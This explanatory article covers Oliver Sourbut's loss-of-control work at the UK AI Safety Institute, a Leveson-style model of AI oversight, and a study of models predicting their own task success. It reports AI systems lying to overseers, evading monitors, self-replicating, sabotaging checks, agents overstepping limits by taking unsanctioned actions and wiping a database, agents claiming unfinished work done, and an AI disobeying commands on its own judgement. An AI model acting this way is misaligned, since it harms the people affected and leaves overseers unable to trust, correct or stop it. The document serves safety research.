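# Oliver Sourbut's work on autonomous systems at the UK AI Safety Institute

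## What was the autonomous systems team for, and what did Sourbut do there?

Oliver Sourbut is an AI safety researcher who worked at the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2024 on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Sourbut did this work for the Autonomous Systems team, which studied AI that acts with little human direction and built tests to measure how dangerous it could become.

The UK government launched AISI in November 2023, at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, then about five months old, and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. AISI tests models, does research and passes its findings to governments and companies,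 but it is not a regulator. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. DSIT (2025) told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. These all involve people misusing AI, but AISI also continued to work on loss of control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate lists two AISI workstreams that address this risk. One designs safeguards to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and the other funds research into systems that act as people intend.

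Definitions vary, but loss of control broadly means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop AI systems. In 2023 DSIT described it as human overseers no longer being able to effectively constrain a system's behaviour. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, distinguishes an active form from a passive one. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, either because someone designed them to or because their goals have drifted from what people intended. In the passive form, people stop exercising proper oversight, for instance because AI decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. The team's tests mainly concern the active form, because people can stop overseeing a system whether or not it has any special abilities.

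### The abilities the team tested for

In February 2024, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, named autonomous systems as one of four areas of AISI's testing, alongside misuse, societal impacts and safeguards, in *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024). The area covered AI systems that act semi-autonomously in the real world, and Hogarth highlighted the abilities to replicate autonomously, deceive humans and create more powerful AI models. DSIT had listed much the same abilities three months earlier under the heading "loss of control".

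Replication matters because it weakens the simplest safeguard, switching the system off. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and it runs on computers that somebody controls. If a model could copy its weights to other machines and start itself there, shutting down the original would leave the copies running. Finding and stopping every copy could be very hard, so a government would want to know about this ability before a model used it.

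Deception undermines oversight in a different way, because overseers rely on what a system reports about its own actions, and testers rely on it behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. For the Bletchley summit, Apollo Research, a partner of AISI, built a simulation in which a language model managed a share portfolio for a fictional company under financial pressure. After receiving an illegal insider tip, the model bought the stock 70% of the time and then frequently lied when its manager asked about the information, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). AISI cautioned that this was one example in a simulated setting and could not be used to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

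Using one AI system to check another was not an easy solution. Redwood Research, also a partner, had a capable model write code with deliberate vulnerabilities and a weaker model look for them. The weaker model missed them about half the time.

DSIT warned that AI capable of building better AI could bring rapid advances. These would leave less time to prepare tests, safeguards and laws, so the Institute, whose mission is to minimise surprise, has good reason to watch for early signs of this ability.

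Tests of this kind measure whether a system can do something, not whether it would, which is harder to determine in a laboratory.

MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, names Alan Cooney as leader of the workstream in its undated profile *Alan Cooney*. The fullest public description of the staff's work is a job advertisement of June 2024, AISI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2024). It gives the team's mission as preventing "catastrophic risks from autonomous AI" and offers places in four sub-teams:

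| Sub-team | Work |
|---|---|
| Agents | Building in-house AI agents that outperform the best publicly available ones, for the other sub-teams to use |
| Self-improvement | Studying and testing for the risk that models improve their own capabilities continuously and rapidly |
| Auto-replication | Studying how AI could copy itself to other hardware, and designing and building tests for it |
| Manipulation and deception | Finding out whether overseers can detect that an AI system is deceiving or manipulating them |

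The Agents sub-team's supporting role is easy to underrate. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so that it can act as well as answer. A model with poor tools may fail a task it could manage with good ones, and a tester would then underestimate its capabilities.

Recruits were to join small groups with a lot of freedom to choose what to investigate. AISI wanted them to build the tests and find ways of "breaking down the space of risks", and it expected the team to research when each risk would become a material danger. Research scientists also had to make the work rigorous enough to influence AI companies and international partners.

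### The April 2024 tests

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, from tests it had run in April on five language models already in public use. It identified the models only by colour. For the autonomous systems tests, AISI (2024) focused on three of them, Purple, Blue and Green, and gave them computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, to complete without human oversight.

Each model worked through a "scaffold", software that let it run Python code, type commands and edit files. To check that the scaffold was good enough, AISI tried it on GAIA, a public test of general AI assistants. It scored 25%, against 32% for the best system then available.

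AISI graded the tasks by how long an expert software engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine or making a web server, would take less than an hour. Long tasks, such as building a web application or improving an agent framework, could take four to 20 hours. Most of the tasks came from GAIA and from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, but AISI wrote one short task and one long one itself. The models had ten attempts at each version of a short task and five at each version of a long one. An attempt ended when the agent finished or used up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The budget was 300,000 tokens for a short task and 10 million for a long one.

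| Model | Short tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Purple and Blue | 20–40% | None |
| Green | Under 10% | Unclear whether tested |

It is unclear whether Green attempted the long tasks. In its post, AISI lists Green among the models that attempted both kinds of task, but then writes that it did not assess Green on the long ones.

The failures differed with task length. On short tasks, the models often made small slips, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks, they began with good plans but then didn't test their solutions enough or correct early mistakes. Sometimes they treated a subtask as complete when it was not.

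These were tests of general competence, and none of the published examples required a model to replicate or to deceive anyone. They are indirectly relevant to the team's three concerns, since a model that cannot sustain several hours of work on a software project is unlikely to manage a long, covert series of steps on unfamiliar machines. The token budget is also a reason for some caution, because AISI reported in 2026 that a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks, so a test can understate what a model can do. In May 2024 AISI wrote that its results gave no assurance that any model was safe or unsafe.

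AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 shows models' success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rising from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. It also shows their success rate on self-replication tests rising from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In May 2026, AISI cited METR's results as implying that the length of software task that AI can handle had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests then took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, in an incident that Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* dates to 28 July 2026.

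### Sourbut's part

Sourbut worked as a senior data scientist and software engineer before moving into AI safety, and was among the first participants in the MATS programme, in 2021–22. At Oxford, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood modelled people who delegate decisions to AI agents (*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, 2024). They distinguished failures of control, where an agent does not act on its user's preferences, from failures of cooperation among the agents.

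Sourbut's biography on the MATS programme's site, *Oliver Sourbut (Oly)*, describes the job at AISI as "loss of control risk modelling and evaluation". In the essay *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), Sourbut writes of having done "some of this loss of control risk modelling" there in 2024. One starting point was a diagram from a book of the same title by Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who works on the safety of complex systems. Sourbut does not claim to have led the work or to have devised AISI's approach to it.

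Risk modelling means setting out the steps and failures that could lead to a harm. AISI's plans at the time make it fairly clear how this fitted into a team that built tests. After the April 2024 exercise, AISI announced a tiered system of tests for agents. The top tier would consist of complete tasks that closely matched its highest-priority risk models, with separate tests of small parts of each task below. Choosing those tasks required first working out the routes to harm. AISI has not published the risk models that Sourbut worked on, so particular tests cannot be traced back to them.

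Sourbut's evaluation work included co-writing the team's published quality standard for tests. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) sets the requirements for anyone submitting a new test to the team's collection. Sourbut is the fifth of seven named authors, after Cooney, and the document does not list their individual contributions. In November 2024 AISI also offered to pay outsiders to build tests for risks from autonomous systems, which suggests how much it wanted to widen the collection.

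Much of the standard is ordinary software discipline, but several of its rules deal with ways in which a test can mislead:

- Scoring must be automatic. Black and colleagues also discourage asking another AI model to give answers a numerical rating, because such ratings have known problems of accuracy and bias.
- Developers must show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one sample of the test. Otherwise a failure might only mean that the task was broken.
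- Every submission must carry a fixed string of characters, so that AISI can detect whether the test has ended up in the text on which companies train their models.
- A test must not encourage an agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world. Developers who want to measure a dangerous ability should simulate the setting or test a harmless part of the task.

Black and colleagues also recommend that a test be hard enough to remain useful for 12 to 24 months and that it measure one capability at a time. They advise developers to ask an expert how they would do the task, since experts often have tools that make it easier than it looks. For long tasks, they suggest testing separate subtasks as well as one complete run, much like the tiers that AISI had announced.

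The results published in April 2024 are credited only to "Technical Staff", so the byline doesn't show whether Sourbut contributed. Sourbut mentions briefly in his essay that "we wrote a paper on [replication] at AISI".

Sourbut now works at the Future of Life Foundation, where the same kind of risk modelling informs decisions about strategy and priorities. The Foundation is separate from the better-known Future of Life Institute.

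## How did Sourbut model loss of control?

Sourbut models loss of control as a breakdown in the network of people, organisations and machines that keep an AI system within safe limits. The idea comes from safety engineering, particularly Leveson's 2012 book. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* lists a talk by Sourbut on the subject in Oxford on 14 May, and Sourbut's essay *Engineering a Safer World* follows that talk closely. Most people can imagine losing control of machines cleverer than themselves, but Sourbut finds the idea "slippery" to analyse or explain.

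The essay does not describe the models that AISI developed from Leveson's diagram, so it shows the approach of the 2024 work but not its results.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability. An engineer can test a valve by itself to estimate its reliability, meaning how likely it is to do what its specification requires. But the engineer can't tell from the valve alone whether the plant is safe, because that depends on what the valve connects to and what happens around it. Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, meaning it exists only at the level of the whole system.

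So an accident can happen without any part breaking. The software of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, treated sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut off the descent engines too early. In Leveson's view, this violated the safety constraint that the engines must run until the craft reaches the ground. Safety engineering then means identifying such constraints and making sure something enforces them. After an accident, investigators need to find out why the enforcement failed, which usually means looking well beyond the last person to touch the controls.

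When gas leaked from the plant at Bhopal in India, the refrigeration system, flare tower, vent scrubber, alarms and water curtain were all out of action. Leveson traces this to long-standing problems, although it looks like terrible luck if you consider only the moment of the leak.

Sourbut concludes that a disaster never has a single root cause. Weaknesses build up first, and an analyst can look for them, like health indicators, before anything goes wrong.

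### Leveson's control structure

AISI started from a diagram of who enforces safety constraints on whom in a regulated American industry such as air transport. The legislature is at the top. Regulators, courts, insurers, unions and industry associations are below it, followed by company management and then the managers of particular projects or operations. The people and automatic controllers that run the physical process are at the bottom.

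Each level constrains the one below it through laws, standards, budgets or work instructions. It needs feedback, such as test results, audits and incident reports, to show whether the constraints are holding. The diagram also includes whistleblowers as a channel between companies and their regulators.

The structure has two branches, one for developing a product and one for operating it, and they have to communicate. For example, an aircraft manufacturer must tell airlines what it assumed in its safety analysis about how they would use the aircraft, and the airlines must report back on how the aircraft performs.

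Leveson lists several ways a level can fail. There may be nobody responsible for a constraint, the instructions may be inadequate, or the level below may not carry them out. Feedback can also be missing, so that a manager who has given unsafe instructions never finds out they were unsafe.

### Thinking up the chain

To apply this to AI, an analyst must first decide which systems to include. Sourbut's principle is to "think up the chain", which means starting with the AI agent and working upwards through whatever oversees it. Sourbut's simplified version of Leveson's diagram has these parts:

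| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Agent | The AI system, acting for a user who may be a person, an organisation or another automated system |
| Deployment and monitoring | Running the agent, watching what it does, and maintaining and updating it |
| Research and development | Designing and building the agent |
| Company leadership | Setting objectives, design constraints and budgets, and receiving reports, sometimes across several companies |
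| Society | Regulators, courts, insurers and public associations |

Sourbut places deployment and research side by side, like Leveson's two branches, with company leadership overseeing both. He also wants to include public debate and democratic decision-making at the top, because societies use these to understand and steer what is happening to them.

Sourbut calls this picture "ridiculously simplified", but an analyst can add detail to any part of it. For example, they might split research and development into separate teams for training, testing and security, each with its own managers and reporting lines. For a broader view, they can instead draw one box around several related systems.

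### Four questions for every controller

The next step is to examine each part of the structure as a controller. Sourbut uses the word for anything from a person riding a unicycle to a government department trying to influence an industry. A safety controller only has to apply enough constraints to keep the process safe, without dictating everything that happens below it.

Sourbut asks four questions about each controller:

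- **Sensing:** what can it observe about the process and its surroundings?
- **Understanding:** can it interpret what it observes and predict what its options would lead to?
- **Deciding:** does it have a sound way of choosing what to do, given its responsibilities?
- **Acting:** can it actually influence the process?

They correspond closely to four conditions that Leveson takes from control theory. A controller must be able to observe the process, have a model of it, have a goal and be able to affect the outcome.

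Sourbut applies the first question to an AI deployer, a company that runs AI agents. The deployer sees what its agents are doing through logs, which are automatic records of their activity. If the logs were false, or if someone had tampered with the evaluations, the deployer would no longer know what its agents were doing. Similarly, if an agent copied itself elsewhere, the deployer would not be monitoring the copy.

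Feedback can also mislead without any tampering. Leveson recounts that in major accidents including Three Mile Island, operators received a signal that a valve had responded to a command when it had not. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve. A log could mislead in much the same way if it recorded an agent's statement that a task was complete. In AISI's April 2024 tests, agents sometimes treated unfinished subtasks as complete.

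Sourbut does not apply the other three questions to the deployer, but a made-up case can illustrate them. Suppose a company's agents maintain software for hospitals, and its logs are accurate.

The company's staff must understand what they read, which requires knowing what the agents can do and what normal activity looks like. If the company has recently switched to a more capable model and the staff still have the old one in mind, they may mistake a worrying entry for a routine one.

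Somebody then has to decide whether to suspend the service. An engineer may recognise the problem but need a manager's approval, and the manager may hesitate because the hospitals have come to depend on the service.

Finally, the company must be able to stop every affected agent quickly without shutting down anything the hospitals need. A stop command that takes an hour to arrive is of little use against software that works in seconds, even if the logs are accurate, the engineer is well informed and the manager is decisive.

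Sourbut treats each weak answer as a sign of a possible hazard, and each improvement as a chance to make the system safer. The same questions apply further up the chain, where a regulator may lack the staff to analyse what it sees and the public may have no effective way to apply pressure.

### When AI acts back on its controllers

Sourbut thinks AI differs from most hazards because it can "act back" on any level of the structure meant to control it. A chemical reactor cannot deceive its operators or lobby the government that regulates it. AI agents are becoming more capable and more general, so in principle they could do both, either because a person directed them to or because they were pursuing an objective nobody intended. Safety engineering then becomes partly a security problem, in which the analyst has to assume that something may be exploiting weaknesses in that structure.

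Leveson's diagram already includes pressure from below, with lobbying by people among the channels that lead up to the legislature. Sourbut is concerned that the controlled process could itself exert the pressure.

Sourbut gives examples at several levels. Propaganda could distort public debate, and lobbying could weaken regulators and courts. During research, sabotage could undermine the checks on new systems. In deployment, an agent could gain access it should not have or escape its monitoring. Users could be tricked or coerced. Replication causes problems at two levels, weakening both the deployer's monitoring and society's ability to step in.

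Sourbut describes loss of control as often being a breach at one or more levels, followed by escalation in "vicious cycles". The first event could be undramatic or even non-technical, such as an unwise decision to deploy a system, an important court ruling or a failure to pass a law in time.

A hypothetical sequence shows how one compromise might contribute to another. A company's monitoring misses a fault in its agents. Its leaders see only clean reports, so they give the agents wider access, and customers reorganise their work around the agents. When a regulator proposes restrictions, the company and its customers have good commercial reasons to oppose them. Each step makes the original fault harder to find or correct, though no single step amounts to loss of control.

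This resembles Leveson's claim that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk. In her account, people adapt to local pressures, such as the need to cut costs, and this wears away safety defences. She also thinks that such migration is predictable and that organisations can detect it through early indicators. This is less clear in Sourbut's version, because an AI system acting against its controllers might hide or falsify the indicators.

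Automating AI research could weaken oversight even if the AI systems behaved well, a risk Sourbut considers underdiscussed. With fewer people involved, there would be fewer potential whistleblowers and less internal scrutiny, and each remaining person would have more influence. A small group may also be easier to corrupt or coerce than a large team, and more likely to make a rash decision. In terms of Leveson's diagram, automation would remove a feedback channel that regulators rely on when a company's official reports are incomplete.

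Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers the same activity but omits this problem. It traces only pathways in which an AI system itself carries out the harmful actions, and it assumes that the system is misaligned and prone to scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer does not share). An analyst using only that map would miss the case in which the AI does exactly what its developers ask and too few people are left to object.

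### Testing the approach

An analyst modelling the routes to loss of control needs to know what counts as loss of control, and experts disagree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared two definitions, each produced by a broad consultation. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, control is lost when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* applies only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". A coding system that wiped a company's production database, despite instructions to change nothing, would arguably meet the first definition but not the second.

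Stix and colleagues then reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to compare. They propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. It begins at about $1.4 billion of economic loss, a threshold adapted from a US national risk assessment.
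- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The labels would help Sourbut's readers, because the essay sets no threshold and its "vicious cycles" could pass through all three degrees. But Stix and colleagues derive them by plotting severity against persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and they use the same estimate of economic damage for both. Their graph therefore cannot show a compromise that does little damage at first but is very hard to reverse, such as an agent that has copied itself widely and done nothing else. Such a case matters in Sourbut's account because it could lead to worse ones.

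The study supports Sourbut's view that danger can build up before any disaster. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarises the study, describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access for one malfunction to trigger a serious event.

Five months before Sourbut's talk, another group had independently applied Leveson's ideas to the same problem. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method built on her work. It has four steps:

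1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. For each control action, such as switching a system off, ask whether harm could result if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it should not, mistimes it or continues it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of those errors might occur.

The third step makes STPA more systematic than Sourbut's essay, in which he asks whether a controller's abilities are adequate but does not go through the controller's actions one by one. Barrett and colleagues used STPA to produce a table of ways control could fail. In one, people refuse to switch a system off because they depend on it. In another, they relax the rules because no accident has happened yet. Barrett and colleagues also describe a system that understands its purpose better than its controller does and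 disobeys a command because obeying would be unsafe, so losing control does not always cause harm.

Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. The table was straightforward to use, and many of its entries applied. This shows the table is practical, but the case was hypothetical and they did not compare the results with those of other methods. They cite earlier work by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

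Their study covers only one simple control loop, in which people oversee a system containing AI while it operates. It leaves out research and development, the management and regulatory layers above the operators, and interactions between AI agents in different systems. Thinking up the chain leads mostly to these areas, so the study supports Sourbut's approach near the bottom of the structure but offers little evidence about the top.

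The wider the structure, the more the result depends on the analyst's judgement. Sourbut writes that there is "an art" to choosing which systems to examine, and does not claim to be especially good at it. Two capable analysts could draw different diagrams of the same company and find different hazards. Barrett and colleagues warn that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard.

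Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people, which may be impossible to control. They suggest that modelling could still be useful in that case by helping designers see that they should not build the system.

Sourbut's essay gives no probabilities, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate any either. Leveson would probably not object, since she considers attempts to extend probabilistic risk assessment to software, management and complex human decisions "disappointing". The events Sourbut describes also influence one another, so an analyst could not simply estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results. Without probabilities, however, a government with a limited budget could learn from Sourbut's model that monitoring, whistleblower protection and replication tests all matter, but not which would reduce the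 risk most.

Better evidence may come slowly. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of AI safety research priorities, describes loss-of-control assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Tests of whether AI systems can replicate themselves or resist shutdown provide early evidence about those abilities, but current systems are not capable enough to cause a full loss of control. Aviation and nuclear power have long used system safety engineering, but according to Singapore AISI, audits of whole systems and organisations are still uncommon in AI.

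## Can AI models predict which tasks they will fail?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (December 2025) tested whether AI models can predict their own success before they attempt a task. The paper lists Sourbut at the Future of Life Foundation, Sid Black at AISI, and the lead author, Casey Barkan, at MATS, which funded the work, and RAND, an American research organisation. It is a later collaboration with an AISI researcher, so it does not show what Sourbut did at the institute.

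The question matters most for agents whose failures can do serious damage. A chatbot that cannot answer a question wastes a little time, but an agent that fails halfway through changing a company's live database may leave the database unusable. The agent's operator would want it to decline the job or ask for help when it is likely to fail, and it can do that reliably only if it can estimate its chances realistically. On a long task, it also has to revise that estimate as it goes to know when to stop.

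Barkan and colleagues use the term "in-advance confidence" for the probability of success a model states before it tries a task. Most earlier research had measured confidence after the model had an answer to judge.

### Single coding tasks

The simplest experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. Barkan and colleagues showed a model each task and asked it to estimate its chance of solving the task in one attempt, warning that a later failure would be very costly. They separately had the model attempt the task. They tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families.

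They scored the predictions in two ways. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, so a model that predicts 80% and achieves 50% is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Discriminatory power is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it can do from those it cannot, measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen task it solved higher confidence than a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

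A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it predicts a 95% chance of success on every task it will solve and 90% on every task it will fail, its AUROC is 1, but it is badly overconfident about the tasks it fails. If it predicts 50% on every task and solves half of them, it isn't overconfident, but it can't tell which tasks it will solve.

All the models overestimated their success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their confidence distinguished tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Among Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, though most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

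### Decisions about work contracts

To give the models a reason to be careful, Barkan and colleagues then had each one act as a software contractor and gave it nine offers in a row. It earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code, and could decline any offer at no cost. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier offers, but it saw results only for the tasks it had accepted.

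If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $1, or 2*p* − 1 dollars, so accepting is profitable on average only when *p* is above 0.5. If a model estimates its chance at 0.7 when it is really 0.4, its predicted profit is 40 cents, but it loses 20 cents on average. Overconfidence does less damage when the true chance is also above 0.5. A model that estimates 0.9 when the true chance is 0.6 will earn less than predicted, but accepting is still the right decision.

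To put half of the contracts within each model's ability, Barkan and colleagues picked out 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. There are 512 ways of arranging solvable and unsolvable tasks in nine places, and they used each arrangement once. They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. A model that accepted every contract would gain $1 as often as it lost $1, so its average profit would be zero. A model that predicted perfectly would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

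Some models learned from failure and others did not. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its predictions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed at about zero, even though its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less confident and much choosier. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of its offers, the same share as a perfect predictor, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable, but Claude Opus 4, a more capable model than several of them, did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained somewhat overconfident, still predicting success more than half the time after failing half of their past tasks.

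Sonnet 3.5 earned more even though its AUROC did not improve, meaning it got no better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. Its confidence was already somewhat informative. It failed more often than average on the contracts it rated lowest, so refusing those was enough to raise its profit.

The main result is that the models made bad decisions because their estimates were too high. Given those estimates, their choices were roughly rational. To show this, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had won or lost so far, then looked in each group for a confidence level above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all of every model's decisions.

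The cut-offs also gave an estimate of each model's attitude to risk. At the cut-off, accepting and declining should be equally attractive, so the chance of winning times the value of a dollar gained must equal the chance of losing times the value of a dollar lost. With a cut-off of 0.75, for example, a dollar lost would count three times as much as a dollar gained. All the models were risk averse, meaning that their cut-offs were above 0.5. A small fall in confidence can take many contracts below a high cut-off, which is why Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate dropped much further than its confidence.

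The rationality result comes with three caveats. A model that accepts nearly every contract will pass the test easily, because a very low cut-off fits almost all its decisions. The instructions also told models to decline any contract they were not confident about, so some of the apparent risk aversion may come from following that instruction. Finally, Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever guides its choices, but argue that the close match between stated confidence and decisions makes this less of a worry.

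### Longer tasks

Real agents usually work in many steps, and Barkan and colleagues expected their predictions to improve as they learned more about a task. They tested five OpenAI models and five Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported fault in existing software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and this limit rarely held it back. After every call, the model estimated its chance of succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the models that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than solving the task.

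All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Just four of the ten models had significantly higher discriminatory power at the end than at the start.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, which separated those from the rest, but their confidence on the tasks they would fail slowly caught up. Most of the OpenAI models improved from step to step, although they too remained overconfident.

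Later studies have found different results on whether confidence measured during a task predicts failure. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on the same model as the one doing the work judged its progress on a harder set of software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, against an actual success rate of 27%. But the estimate fell by similar amounts whether the work was going to succeed or fail, so the drop was of little use as a warning. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long search tasks, found that confidence predicted failure weakly early on and much better close to the end. For now, a supervisor could not safely decide when to interrupt an agent based only on changes in its confidence.

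### Hidden reasoning and human baselines

Many recent models can work through a problem in hidden reasoning before they reply. Barkan and colleagues switched this off for the single tasks and the contracts, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem first and then predicted that it would succeed. Those two experiments therefore do not show how well such models predict with reasoning switched on. The multi-step experiment provides some evidence on this, since its tasks were too long to solve in hidden reasoning alone. It included four models with reasoning switched on, which did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

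The study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the models are unusually bad at predicting what they can finish. Programmers are often wrong about this too. Barkan and colleagues cite research by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which models distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as people did, or better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) included a human tester, who had a lower calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) than any of the models. But this was only one person, and neither comparison involved long coding tasks.

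### Whether newer models are still overconfident

The latest models in the study were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have superseded all those it tested. Most of the models researchers have tested since are also overconfident.

The closest follow-up is *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026), which cites Barkan and colleagues. Like them, Suvarna and colleagues asked for a prediction before the model took any action. Their tasks involved typing commands into a computer terminal, for instance to configure a system or repair software. They averaged five predictions per task and compared the average with the results of up to 32 attempts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch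 of mathematics. The table also includes Kaddour and colleagues' most extreme result for predictions made in advance.

| Study | Model | Tasks | Overconfidence before starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 software tasks | 77 points |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Two sets of terminal tasks | 13 and 15 points |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Tmax-9B | The same | 22 and 24 points |
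| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | The same | 38 and 41 points |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 51 points |

The terminal results suggest that stronger models are better calibrated, but the evidence comes from only one large model, GLM-5.2, and two small enough to run on a consumer device. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none. All three models lowered their predictions on the harder set of tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

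The model's predictions implied that it would settle about 54 of the 87 mathematical conjectures, but it settled nine. Settling nine open conjectures is a considerable achievement, and it shows that a model can be very capable and still misjudge its limits. The 51-point gap between its predicted and actual success rates probably exaggerates its usual overconfidence, because the model chose the problems itself and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. That rule favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

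Its ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use these ratings to decide what to try first, but not to forecast the number of proofs.

The difference between ranking and forecasting matters because someone with a record of past results can correct a model's inflated estimates. Kaddour and colleagues asked models to look for bugs in finished work before rating it, which made the models less overconfident. But GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally on good and bad work, and a simple statistical correction of its original ratings gave better calibration than the bug search. Such a correction can't separate the tasks a model will solve from those it will fail if the model gives both the same confidence.

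The evidence on the newest models comes from predictions made after the work, so it is not directly comparable. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, long engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft. Each model then read the log of its own run and predicted its score on test cases it had not seen. All fourteen overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. In about half the runs, the model had noted a risk that its solution would not work on new cases, but its predictions for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

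At least one model, Claude Opus 5, is an exception. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models to rate programs they had just rebuilt. Opus 5 usually rated its work too low, typically by more than 10 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol consistently rated its work too high. However, Opus 5's average score was about 97%, which left it almost no room to overestimate, so it may not underestimate itself on tasks it often fails.

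Barkan and colleagues infer that models' poor knowledge of their own abilities currently limits several kinds of misalignment risk, but that this could change quickly as calibration improves. They also propose combining measurements of this self-knowledge with mathematical threat models. Doing so could supply some of the numbers missing from Sourbut's risk modelling.

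## What does Sourbut think governments can do about AI safety?

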